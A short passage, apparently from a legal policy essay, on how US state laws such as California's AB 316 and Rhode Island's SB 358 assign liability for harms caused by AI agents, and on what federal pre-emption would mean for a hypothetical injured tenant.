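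States have mostly adjusted fault-based law. California's AB 316 removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, and Colorado's new law divides fault in certain discrimination cases. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, went further and proposed strict liability for developers of some AI models when the AI injures people who weren't using it. The tenant would fit that description. But the AI's conduct would have to count as negligence or another wrong if a person did it, which is hard to show if each agent acted reasonably on the information it had.

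Federal pre-emption could therefore matter a great deal even if Congress never mentions groups of agents. If Congress replaced state AI laws with only a duty of care, states could no longer experiment with a presumption or a fund for harms that such groups cause. The tenant would gain a federal claim against careless companies, but state negligence law already provides one.
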